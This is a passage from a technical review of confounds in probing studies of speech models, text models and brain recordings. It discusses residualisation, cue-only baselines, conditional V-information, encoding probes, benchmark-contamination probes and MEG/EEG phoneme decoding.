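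Ordinary shuffling can miss leakage. In one simulation, the feature and the target were related only through the cue, yet regressing out the cue raised the share of variance explained from 0.29 to 0.42. The leak came from a relationship between the feature's distribution and the cue, which ordinary shuffling destroyed. Shuffling the feature only among items with the same cue value preserved that relationship and revealed the leak. This is easy to do when the cue has a few values, but harder when it is continuous or when there are several cues.

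Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models, though they don't rule it out. This finding is a good reason to combine residualisation with linear probes. Several of the speech studies described earlier used probes with a hidden layer or gradient boosting, and would need the shuffling test if they added residualisation. The sparse features that Koriagin and colleagues extracted from a text-to-speech model would need particular care. Most of these features are exactly zero for most inputs, and regression replaces each zero with minus the value predicted from the cue. A nonlinear probe could recover the cue from those values.

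## Measuring what the target adds beyond the cue

In residualisation, a researcher alters the activations and trains the probe on what is left. The researcher can instead leave the activations unchanged, enter the cue as a separate predictor, and measure how much adding the activations improves prediction over the cue alone.

### The cue-only baseline

A cue-only baseline measures how well a classifier performs when it is given only the cue. Text researchers call this a partial-input baseline. Examples are the word counts that matched speech models on spoken requests and the ten acoustic measurements that partly predicted emotion. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful baseline shows that a cue exists but not that models use it.

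Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, used such baselines to interpret word probes. Their linear probes identified the spoken word from among 8,217 using a single frame of HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0, with more than 90% accuracy in the best layers. But a frame that identifies the current phoneme and its two neighbours (a triphone) also narrows down the word. Guessing the most common word for each triphone scores 50.3%. Guessing from the word's length scores 14.9% for words of three phonemes and less than 0.5% for words of four to six. The probe's lead is much larger over the length baseline than over the triphone baseline, so a lead over a weak baseline means little.

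Even higher accuracy than triphones doesn't show that the models represent words as units, because the probe might be using sequences of four or five phonemes. When Huo and Dunbar regressed out the triphones, accuracy on words of three to six phonemes dropped substantially but stayed well above the baselines in the best layers. They acknowledge that the models may still be combining sounds over longer stretches.

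The gap can also miss a target that the representation does encode. It equals gains (items that only the probe gets right) minus losses (items that only the baseline gets right). In the earlier recording-level example, the cue alone scores 95% and a probe on the consonant feature alone scores 80%. Gains are 4% of all items and losses are 19%, so the gap is −15 points, even though the probe is right on four-fifths of the items that the cue gets wrong.

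A baseline near chance doesn't prove that the data are free of cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) added a code word to each sentence in a data set of sentence pairs, so that only the two words together revealed the label. A classifier given one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model given both could score perfectly. A linear baseline given the two code words as separate cues would also fail, because the label depends on their pairing and not on a sum of their contributions. A network can compute such pairings and encode the result so that a linear probe can read it. The baseline should therefore include combinations of cues or use a more flexible classifier than the probe.

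### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, start from a representation that encodes only the parts of speech that the word itself doesn't determine. Because few words are ambiguous, a probe on this representation scores below a probe on word identity, and the gap is negative. To measure what the representation contributes, they give the cue to both probes:

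1. Train a probe on the cue, with zeros in place of the representation.
2. Train a second probe on the cue and the representation joined into one vector.
3. Subtract the first probe's held-out performance from the second's.

If performance is the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives the correct label, the result estimates a quantity called conditional V-information. Here V is the family of probes that the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced V-information because ordinary information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. By the ordinary measure, an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text. The remaining uncertainty about a label $y$, given some input $r$, is the average loss of the best probe in the family:

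$$H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid r)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](y)\big]$$

With $c$ for the cue and $h$ for the representation, conditional V-information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to y\mid c)=H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid c)-H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid c,h)$$

In the recording-level example, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. It falls to 0.29 bits given the cue, and to 0.23 bits given both the cue and the consonant feature. The table compares conditional probing with the simple gap.

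| What the representation encodes | Gap in accuracy | Information on its own (bits) | Gap in bits | Conditional information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording level only | 0 points | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Consonant only | −15 points | 0.28 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0 points | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The conditional column is positive exactly when the representation encodes the consonant. This holds only because the performance measure accounts for confidence. Accuracy is 95% both with the cue alone and with the cue plus the consonant, because the consonant is never strong enough evidence to change the prediction made from the cue.

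Bits are less familiar than AUC, and a high AUC can correspond to a small fraction of a bit. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.82 corresponds to about 0.25 bits. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) measured both in audio-language models. For telling questions from statements by intonation, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.83, and a linear probe extracted 0.23 to 0.41 bits out of a possible 1. They conclude that the model's code for intonation is weaker than the high AUC implies, but under the normal assumption the two measures roughly agree. The measures also came from different readouts, since the AUC used the model's own output weights and the bits used a trained probe.

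#### Parts of speech in text models

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, using its context-free vector for each word as the cue. They were testing Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that probes find more grammar in ELMo's first contextual layer because words are easier to recognise from that layer.

| Property | Gap, layer 1 | Gap, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
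| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning on the word halves the difference between the layers, which partly supports the suggestion. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer Transformer, the simple gap indicates that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available from the word fades, while the part that depends on context persists into much deeper layers.

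In the sentiment row, the conditional value for layer 1 is 0.01 bits lower than the gap. In theory it can't be lower, because giving the second probe the cue can't make the best possible probe worse, so this discrepancy gives a rough idea of the error in these figures. The remaining 0.02-bit difference between ELMo's layers on part of speech is not much larger.

In theory, conditional information can't be negative, because a probe can give the representation zero weight. In practice, the 768 extra inputs can lead a probe to overfit and score worse than a probe given only the cue. A penalty on large weights can cause the opposite error. If it restrains the weight on the cue, the cue-only probe underuses the cue, and a representation that encodes the same cue on a larger scale seems to add information. Exempting the cue's weights from the penalty prevents this.

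Conditional probing cannot help when the cues fully determine the label, as in the aspiration experiment, because the conditional information is then zero no matter what HuBERT represents.

### When the network has a better version of the cue

The zero for recording level in the table above assumes that the researcher measures the level without error. Suppose instead that the measurement is wrong for a random 10% of recordings, while the network still encodes the true level. The measured cue then agrees with the label for only 86% of items and leaves 0.58 bits of uncertainty. These are the new values:

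| What the representation encodes | Conditional information, exact cue | Conditional information, cue wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Recording level only | 0 | 0.30 |
| Consonant only | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.35 |

A representation that encodes nothing about the consonant now adds 0.30 bits, twice as much as one that encodes only the consonant. It does so by supplying the true recording level where the researcher's measurement is wrong.

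Social scientists have the same problem when they claim that one trait predicts an outcome beyond another. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated common tests of such claims in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* and found very high false positive rates, in some cases almost 100%. The rates were highest with large samples and moderately reliable measurements. More recordings therefore don't protect a probing study from false positives, because they make a spurious contribution more likely to reach statistical significance.

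A network may also encode a cue in more detail than the researcher measures it, even when the measurement is accurate. For example, the researcher may enter loudness as one average per clip while the network encodes how it rises and falls, or enter the previous phone as a label while the network encodes how the speaker pronounced it. In either case, a positive result means that the network encodes something beyond the researcher's version of the cue, which might be the target or more detail about the cue.

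The researcher can compare HuBERT with acoustic features or an untrained network. If either also adds 0.30 bits beyond the measured cue, a similar value for HuBERT is not evidence of a phoneme category. The researcher can also add finer measurements of the cue and check whether the conditional information keeps falling.

### Syntax and the bag of words

Speech models seem to encode grammar, but the words of a sentence also reveal a good deal about its grammar. *Wave to Syntax* (2023) examined this for self-supervised speech models and for models trained to connect speech with images. One probe predicted the depth of an utterance's syntax tree, which is the number of levels of phrases nested inside one another. The other tested whether the models' activations could predict how similar two utterances' trees are, as measured by a tree kernel, which counts the fragments the trees share.

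Length and vocabulary are obvious cues to tree depth. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, and words like "because" and "which" usually introduce another clause. The study therefore also ran its probes on two reference representations: the number of words in the utterance, and a bag of words, which counts each word and ignores order. It plots the variance explained across layers but gives no table of values. It concludes that most of the syntax the probes recovered is entangled with the words, so the models' lexical information might account for it.

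This comparison doesn't show how much syntax the models encode independently of words. The bag of words comes from a correct transcript, whereas a speech model has to recover the words from audio. A model could therefore encode some sentence structure and still score no better than the bag of words, just as the consonant-only representation scored below the cue. Joining the word counts to the activations, as in conditional probing, would measure what the activations add.

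### Predicting the representation instead of the label

Shen and colleagues' 2026 study of decodability, introduced earlier, takes a different approach from *Wave to Syntax*. Its encoding probe reverses the direction of the regression, predicting the network's activations from known properties of the speech. The regression can include many properties at once, and the researcher removes one set at a time to see how much worse the prediction becomes.

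The activations came from single frames of wav2vec 2.0, about 230,000 of them from 100 hours of read audiobooks. Shen and colleagues described each frame with five sets of features:

- **Acoustics:** 25 measurements, including pitch, loudness and vocal resonances.
- **Phones:** the probability of each phone at that moment, according to an automatic recogniser.
- **Speaker:** one column for each speaker.
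- **Words:** a 100-dimensional vector for the current word, the same in every sentence, from the text model fastText.
- **Syntax:** the word's part of speech, grammatical relation and depth in the syntax tree, plus the depth of the whole tree, the word's position and the number of words in the utterance.

They fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large weights and tested it on held-out frames. The error measure is unexplained variance (UV), the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the total squared variation of the activations around their mean:

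$$\mathrm{UV}=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}=1-R^2$$

A UV of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means no better than predicting the average. A feature set's contribution is how much UV rises when the researcher refits the regression without it.

A predictor set's contribution is the rise in unexplained variance (UV) when that set is removed, so it measures only what the set adds beyond the others. Suppose a representation encodes only recording level, and we predict it from the level and the b/p label, which have a correlation of 0.9. UV is 0 with both predictors and 1 with neither. Removing the label leaves UV at 0, so the label's contribution is correctly 0. Removing the level raises UV only to 0.19, because the label still predicts 81% of the variance. The level's contribution is therefore 0.19, even though the level alone explains all the variance. A small contribution can thus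 mean that two sets overlap heavily.

#### Speaker and phone

The best decoding scores for wav2vec 2.0 were 94.5% for the speaker, at layer 12, and 70.3% for the phone, at layer 9. The phone was easier to decode than the speaker only in layers 5 to 9.

The encoding probe gave a different ranking. Removing the acoustics raised the UV more than removing the speaker did at every layer, and removing the phones also raised it more. The same was true after Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech, and the speaker's contribution became even smaller.

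The results are compatible because a probe can decode a property that has only a small effect on the representation, as long as that effect is reliable. Suppose a representation has 100 independent activations with equal variance, and one of them encodes the speaker's sex perfectly. A linear probe could decode sex with 100% accuracy, even though sex would explain only 1% of the representation's total variance.

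This makes the encoding probe useful for judging the risk of a confound. A property with two equally common values that shifts the vectors by $d$ accounts for a variance of $\lVert d\rVert^2/4$. In the earlier geometric argument, the squared lengths of the two shifts determined whether a heavily penalised probe follows the target or the cue. Such a probe is therefore likely to pick up a cue that contributes much more to the representation than the target does.

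The largest effect appeared in a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained further to identify speakers. In its top layers, removing the speaker raised the UV from near 0 to almost 1, while removing the phones or the acoustics barely changed it. Probes could still decode phones from those layers with non-trivial accuracy. But Shen and colleagues had trained this model on the same 100-hour collection they used for the probes, so it had learned to separate these speakers. Another speaker-identification model, trained on different recordings, gave results much like those of the original wav2vec 2.0.

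Audiobook readers usually record themselves, so the speaker columns in these data can absorb the effects of the microphone and the room as well as the voice.

#### Syntax beyond words

Removing the word vectors raised the UV more than removing the syntax features did, in both wav2vec 2.0 and the text model BERT. Removing only the syntax features still raised it, and both effects were larger in BERT. Shen and colleagues conclude that lexical correlations don't fully account for the syntax that probes decode.

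That conclusion is less secure because the syntax set includes the word's position and the length of the utterance. Neither is a grammatical feature, and the word vectors explain only about 1% of the variance in each. If wav2vec 2.0 encodes how far into the recording a frame is, the regression will count that information as syntax. Putting position and length in a separate set, and keeping that set in every regression, would rule out this explanation.

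The word vectors also capture word identity imperfectly. A linear classifier predicts the part of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy, although many words nearly always belong to one category. The part-of-speech labels may therefore supply information about the word that the vectors don't make linearly available. This is another case of a badly measured cue, and using a column for each common word would control for word identity more strictly.

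#### Feature sets of different sizes

A feature set with more columns can explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues reduced the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, the size of the acoustic set, the vectors' contribution fell to about 57% of its original value on average. At 10 dimensions, it fell to about 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore advise caution in ranking feature sets against each other and are more confident in comparing one set across models. Words may rank above syntax partly because of the sizes of the two sets.

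The speaker set contributes less to the original model than the acoustic set, even though its roughly 250 speakers give it far more columns, so size doesn't explain its low ranking. However, the speaker set can describe only what stays the same throughout a speaker's recordings, whereas the acoustic measurements change from frame to frame.

Removing a set also makes the regression smaller, which could itself change the error. To test this, Shen and colleagues kept every column but shuffled the values of the chosen set across frames. The results closely matched those from removing the set. Drawing different random frames also made almost no difference. These checks cover how the regression was fitted but not which features were chosen. A property left out of the regression, such as speaking rate, can still inflate the apparent contribution of whichever set it correlates with.

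#### Contribution and use

Like conditional probing, the encoding probe is correlational, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. It measures how much of the variation in the activations is associated with a property, but the network's later layers may not use that variation.

Syntax probes on text models illustrate the problem. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested whether models whose activations yield better syntax trees also do better on BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. None of its three kinds of syntax probe was a statistically significant predictor of overall performance. For individual grammatical phenomena, the only significant correlations were between two of the probes and anaphor agreement, the rule that makes "she saw herself" grammatical and "she saw himself" ungrammatical.

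## The same problem in text models and brain recordings

Researchers train similar probes on text models and brain recordings, and surface cues confound the results in similar ways. A probe on a text model may detect which dataset a question came from instead of the reasoning the question requires. A decoder trained on the brain activity of people listening to a story may detect changes in loudness instead of phonemes.

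### Reasoning types drawn from different datasets

Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of some evidence. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text model Qwen3-14B represents the three differently. They took 250 questions of each type from benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for induction and αNLI for abduction. For each question, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

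Each type came from its own benchmark, so identifying the benchmark is the same task as identifying the type, and a probe for the benchmark also scored 100%. The laughter and emotion probes on CosyVoice3 had the same flaw, because their positive and neutral clips came from different speech corpora. The benchmarks differ in topic, vocabulary and number of answer options (two in αNLI, four in the others). Without αNLI, every question has the same number of options, yet the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so it had other cues. Sahoo and colleagues report that the number of options alone gives an accuracy of 33.3%, which is chance. But a classifier that made full use of it would score 66.7%, by getting every αNLI question right and assigning all the others to one of the two remaining types.

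They then regressed the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's answer out of the activations. A probe on the residuals identified the type only about 33.5% of the time, so they concluded that the original separation came entirely from format. But the benchmark coincides with the label, and regressing out such a cue reduces a linear probe to chance accuracy whatever the model represents, as proved earlier. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and suggest repeating it without the benchmark. LogiQA and ARC would probably still be easy to separate in that version, because they have the same number of options and only regressing out answer length could bring them closer together.

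Removing answer length is also questionable. The model writes its answer after the activations are recorded. If deductive questions make the model reason at more length, length is a result of the type of reasoning, and regressing it out removes part of the target.

Two other tests don't depend on the regression. In one, Sahoo and colleagues compared each written answer with descriptions of the three styles of reasoning. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they treat as barely above the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But if the figure covers all 750 answers, it is more than five standard errors above chance. The topics of the questions could also have raised the match rate, so the result is weak evidence either way.

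The other test steered the model by adding the difference between the average activations of two reasoning types while the model worked on questions it had previously got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size (p = 0.286). With at most 15 questions, the difference is about one question, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The steering direction also mixed reasoning type with benchmark, and a direction that reflected only reasoning type might have worked better.

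The study shows that 100% accuracy with this design is not evidence of separate representations of reasoning. A better test would add a second benchmark for each type of reasoning, and Sahoo and colleagues mention FOLIO for deduction and AbductionRules for abduction. A probe trained on LogiQA and αNLI and tested on FOLIO and AbductionRules could not succeed by recognising the benchmarks, although it could still use any format difference that both pairs share.

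### Neighbouring words

The vector for the p of "speak" probably contains a trace of the preceding [s]. BERT's vector for a word contains similar traces of the words around it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small classifiers to identify a word's neighbours from its vector alone, choosing from a vocabulary of 8,282. At the best layers, the classifiers identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. Accuracy was 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for those three away. In BERT's input layer, before any word's vector can depend on the others, all these scores were between 6% and 12%.

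A grammar probe could exploit these traces. "Walk" is usually a noun after "the" and a verb after "they", so a probe that detects the previous word can often label "walk" correctly even if the vector contains no grammatical category. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that any study claiming to find linguistic structure should rule out this explanation, and that the usual baselines can't. For the reasons given earlier, neither high selectivity nor a lead over an untrained network rules it out.

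Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment shows that information about neighbouring words is available to syntax probes, but not that the probes rely on it. Conditional probing, with the neighbouring words as the cue, could test whether they do. Neighbouring words can also be recovered more accurately from BERT than from ELMo, whose best scores for the adjacent words are about 44%. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that BERT's better results on syntax probes may therefore reflect a better record of the context instead of a better representation of grammar. The same question arises when one speech model scores higher than another on a phoneme probe.

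### Syntax in nonsense sentences

Word meaning is another cue to syntax. In "the soup that the guests liked boiled", a probe could link "boiled" to "soup" from their meanings alone, since soup boils and guests don't. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed much of this cue by replacing words with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They used the test sentences of a corpus of English web text with hand-checked syntax trees, and replaced a word whenever they had an invented one with the same part of speech and grammatical form, so the trees stayed the same.

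They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on both versions of the corpus. One probe recovers the grammatical links between words and is scored by the percentage it gets right. This score fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. BERT still beat the best baseline, which combined context-free word vectors with word positions, by 20.4 points.

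The other probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words in the tree, and its score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. For some models, the probe lost almost all of its advantage over a baseline that ignores the words and always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length.

| Model | Lead over the most common tree, ordinary sentences | Lead, nonsense sentences |
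|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

GPT-2 scored 0.580 on the nonsense sentences, slightly less than the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next.

These baselines do well partly because the probes use a simple version of syntax. It ignores the direction and type of each link, which leaves only 125 possible trees for a five-word sentence. With directions and the 36 link types used in the corpus, there would be over a billion.

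Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes relied partly on meaning, and decline to draw conclusions about the models' syntax. The drop could also come from the change in words. The probes were trained on the vectors of ordinary words, and the vectors of invented words may lie in an unfamiliar part of the space. The models may also analyse invented words less well, because an invented word doesn't show whether it is a noun or a verb, which is grammatical information as much as meaning. Training a probe on nonsense sentences would help to separate these explanations, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell didn't have enough invented words. There is a similar uncertainty about Kirby and colleagues' Mandarin tone probes, which were trained on whole utterances and failed on isolated syllables.

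Speech researchers can use the same approach. The database behind the aspiration experiment includes invented words, and a probe can't use word identity to classify stops in words absent from its training data. Testing on invented words wouldn't remove the cue from the neighbouring sound, because an invented word that starts with "sp" still has an [s] before the p.

### Text that the model may have seen in training

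A model's score on a benchmark may reflect memory instead of ability if the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. Researchers can look for such contamination by training a probe to separate the benchmark's items from reference items that the model is believed not to have seen. But the probe may instead be detecting other differences between the two sets of text, for example because one set is newer.

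In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) therefore first trains a classifier on surface information alone, including character sequences, lengths, averaged word vectors and the probabilities that another text model assigns to the items. On WikiMIA, which separates older Wikipedia text from newer, this classifier scored about 0.856 without using the tested model's processing of the text, so a high probe score on WikiMIA is not evidence of memory. On training and validation texts from the Pile, a large public training corpus, the surface classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, which is close to chance.

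The obvious next step is to subtract the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's and treat any excess as evidence of memory. In simulations with no contamination, this went badly wrong as Braun gave the surface classifier more features:

| Number of surface features | Surface classifier's accuracy | False detections of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53% |
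| 1,200 | 0.570 | 99% |

The underlying difference between the two sets was the same in every row. The surface classifier detected it less accurately when it had more features to fit from the same number of items, so the probe seemed to have an advantage. The same problem could affect speech studies that compare a network with a large set of acoustic features. A baseline with 880 inputs may do worse than a smaller one because it is harder to fit, which would make HuBERT look better than it is.

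Braun's alternative compares layers with one another. Let $A_\ell$ be the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $A_s$ the surface classifier's accuracy. If the weights $w_\ell$ on the layers add up to zero, the baseline cancels:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - A_s) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell$$

This test detects only accuracy that changes with depth in a chosen way, so it misses any memory signal that is equally strong at every layer. It also assumes that surface differences are equally easy to read at every layer, which turned out to be false. Braun checked this by splitting the reference items into two groups that differed on a surface property. Neither group contained benchmark items, so any separation between them should come from surface differences. On the WikiMIA reference items, accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points across the layers of a small model. Braun therefore subtracts the accuracy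 of this "placebo" comparison at each layer from that of the real comparison.

The cleanest test used models whose training data included a random selection of test items from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Other researchers had inserted each selected item 7 or 50 times and kept the rest out. Random selection removes systematic differences between the two groups, and the surface classifier scored only 0.508 to 0.515. One of four comparisons initially gave p = 0.0075, unexpectedly for the items repeated 7 times rather than 50. But the placebo profile is an estimate, and it depended heavily on how Braun happened to split the reference items. After Braun accounted for that uncertainty, p rose to 0.0745. No comparison in the study supported a finding of contamination, although the method could have missed weak effects.

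Random assignment is the best protection against cues that nobody has thought of, but speech researchers can't always use it. For example, they can randomly assign speakers to microphones, but they can't choose at random which English words contain an [s].

### Phonemes and acoustic edges in the brain

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they look for phonemes in the brain activity of people listening to speech. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that this activity produces outside the head, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Many studies use an encoding model, which predicts the recording from features of the speech, much as Shen and colleagues predicted the activations of wav2vec 2.0.

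Earlier encoding studies found that predictions of brain responses improved when articulatory features, such as voicing and tongue position, were added to a spectrogram. Researchers took this as a sign that the brain converts sound into phoneme-like categories. Daube, Ince and Gross (2019), in *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, looked for a simpler explanation. They recorded MEG from 24 people listening to a 55-minute story and compared several sets of features. The gains below are increases in the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

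| Added to the spectrogram | Extra features | Gain over the spectrogram alone |
|---|---|---|
| Articulatory features | 23 | 0.009 |
| Start times of phonemes, without their identity | 1 | 0.008 |
| Filters for patterns across time and frequency | 455 | 0.010 |
| Acoustic edges | 31 | 0.017 |
| Acoustic edges and articulatory features | 54 | 0.018 |

The second row shows that most of the gain from articulatory features comes from their timing. A single feature that marks when each phoneme starts, whatever the phoneme is, does almost as well as all 23. The acoustic edges, which mark how fast the energy in each frequency band is rising and ignore any fall, do better still. Adding articulatory features to the edges gave a negligible further gain of 0.0013. About 99% of the information about the brain signal in the articulatory features' predictions was also in the edges' predictions. The main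 pattern held in EEG recordings of 13 other people.

Daube and colleagues also examined an earlier decoding result, in which classifiers trained on EEG from around the start of each phoneme could distinguish vowels, nasals, plosives and fricatives. They replicated this with MEG, then used an encoding model to predict what the brain signal would look like if it followed only the loudness of the speech. Classifiers could also decode the four classes from this artificial signal, and the real recordings contained no further information about them.

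The same control would work on a speech model. A researcher can regress the activations on the measured cues and then build an artificial activation vector for each item:

$$\tilde h_i = \hat\beta^\top c_i + r_{\pi(i)}$$

The first term is the activation predicted from the cues $c_i$, and the second is the residual of a randomly chosen other item. The residual adds noise to the prediction, without which weak cues would look easy to read. In the MEG study, the artificial signal contained roughly ten times as much information about the phoneme classes as the real signal. If a probe scores as well on $\tilde h$ as on the real activations, the cues are enough to explain its score.

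A cue may be sufficient without being used, because the regression also captures any effect of the target that is correlated with the cue. In the earlier recording-level example, a probe has an AUC of 0.80 on the representation that encodes only the consonant. Artificial activations built from recording level alone would give an AUC of 0.82, although the representation doesn't encode the level separately. Similarly, the encoding model could attribute some of the brain's real phoneme response to loudness.

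Daube and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that phonemes contribute nothing, because they modelled one location on each side of the brain and MEG blurs together the activity of large groups of neurons. But the original inference from better predictions to phoneme categories fails, since simpler features predicted the same activity and more.

### Removing loudness and pitch from brain activity

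Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022) combined several controls in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*. They recorded MEG from 21 people who each heard two hours of stories in synthetic voices (50,518 phonemes). They predicted the brain signal from the loudness and pitch of the preceding 200 milliseconds, subtracted the prediction, and then looked for 31 features in the remaining signal. Fourteen were phonetic, such as voicing and place of articulation. The others described how predictable each phoneme was, its position in the word or sentence, and whether it began or ended a unit such as a syllable.

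Many of these features go together, so they used a method called back-to-back regression. On half of the data, they trained a linear decoder to predict each feature from the 208 sensors. On the other half, they regressed the decoder's output on the true values of all 31 features. With $X$ as the brain signal, $g_f$ as the decoder for feature $f$ and $y_k$ as the true value of feature $k$,

$$\hat y_f = X g_f, \qquad \hat y_f \approx \sum_{k=1}^{31} \beta_{fk}\, y_k$$

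The result for feature $f$ is $\beta_{ff}$, the weight on its own true values, averaged over 100 random splits.

Suppose a decoder trained to detect "b" actually responds to the recording level. If the level is among the features, the second regression gives it all the weight and gives "b" zero. Otherwise, "b" gets a positive weight and the confound goes unnoticed. None of the 31 features was an acoustic measurement, so only the first step protected against acoustic cues.

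The decoders could detect phonetic features from about 50 to 300 milliseconds after a phoneme began. Accuracy was only about 51 to 52%, where chance is 50%, but the large number of phonemes made the results highly significant. Such a small effect could come from a small part of an acoustic cue that the first step missed. That step controlled for overall loudness but not for the energy in separate frequency bands. Its linear filter could respond to changes in loudness but could not keep only the rises, as the edge features of Daube and colleagues do. It also removed direct effects of loudness only up to 200 milliseconds later, while phonetic decoding continued until about 300.

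Gwilliams and colleagues ran the same analysis on a spectrogram of the stories. Phonetic features that were easier to decode from the sound were also easier to decode from the brain, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Acoustic information remaining in the brain signal could explain this correlation, but so could the brain deriving phonetic features from acoustics.

The two analyses also differed in how stable the informative pattern was. In the brain, a phonetic feature could be decoded for around 300 milliseconds, but any one pattern across sensors was informative for only about 80. In the spectrogram, the same pattern worked throughout. Gwilliams and colleagues conclude that the brain actively transforms its input in a way that keeps successive phonemes apart. The comparison is good evidence for a transformation, but it doesn't show what is being transformed, because a response to an acoustic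 edge would also produce changing patterns if it moved across the sensors.

#### Six levels of language in the same recordings

A follow-up study, *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, 2025), used some of the same recordings and removed loudness and pitch in the same way. It covered 54 features at six levels, from phonetics to meaning, and found all six levels in the brain activity around the end of each word. Higher-level features generally appeared earlier and lasted longer.

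Two of the levels concerned syntax. "Syntactic operation" describes what a word does to the sentence structure, such as completing a phrase. "Syntactic state" covers properties such as how deeply a word is embedded in the sentence. The team could decode both from the spectrogram at certain times, because they correlate with the silences before and after sentences. It could not decode word meaning or part of speech and related properties.

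That negative result is evidence against a confound from silences and similar cues, but weaker evidence against one from word identity, because a linear decoder given the energy in 50 frequency bands can't recognise words well. If the brain responds differently to particular words, a decoder could use those responses to predict part of speech even if the brain doesn't represent grammatical categories, and the spectrogram test would not reveal this.

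Gwilliams and colleagues found another problem with syntactic state by simulating brain responses. Neighbouring words usually have similar values, so a response to the previous or next word also carries information about the current word's value. Even when each simulated response was brief, syntactic state could be decoded for much longer than the response lasted. They therefore advise caution about how long the brain appears to maintain syntactic state. The other features didn't show this effect in the simulations. Researchers could run the same check on phone probes of speech models whenever the label changes slowly, as it does for properties shared across a whole syllable or word.

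### An EEG baseline that is perfect by definition

In *CIPHER*, Madishetty (2026) tried to identify speech sounds from the EEG of 24 people who listened to single phonemes, syllables and short words. In some trials, the experimenters used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the brain that controls the lips or the tongue. The CIPHER network distinguished stops from fricatives with up to 100% accuracy, but the site of the pulses was partly correlated with the type of sound. The network could therefore have used traces of the pulses to tell the sounds apart. It could also have used the brain's ordinary response to the sudden burst of a stop or the continuous hiss of a fricative.

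To remove the first cue, Madishetty used only trials without pulses and tested on people left out of training. A logistic regression on two kinds of EEG features then gave these accuracies:

| Task | Chance | EEG, averaged response | EEG, signal dynamics | Stimulus information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven phonemes | 0.091 | 0.104 | 0.129 | 1.000 |
| Stop or fricative | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.708 | 1.000 |
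| Lips or tongue tip | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.522 | 1.000 |
| Voiced or voiceless | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.482 | 1.000 |
| Consonant or vowel | 0.500 | 0.552 | 0.656 | 1.000 |

The 95% interval for the first phoneme score is 0.088 to 0.122, which includes chance. The interval for the second, 0.114 to 0.144, doesn't.

Madishetty built the classifier in the last column from the experiment's record of each stimulus. It scores 1.0 because that record determines the label. If the recording was a "b", the phoneme was /b/. A classifier built this way would score 1.0 in any experiment where people listen to labelled sounds, even one that recorded a perfect phoneme code in the brain, so its score can't show that the EEG decoder relied on acoustics. A more useful baseline would be a classifier built from measurements of the sound, such as its loudness over time. Researchers could then test how much adding the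 EEG improves its predictions.

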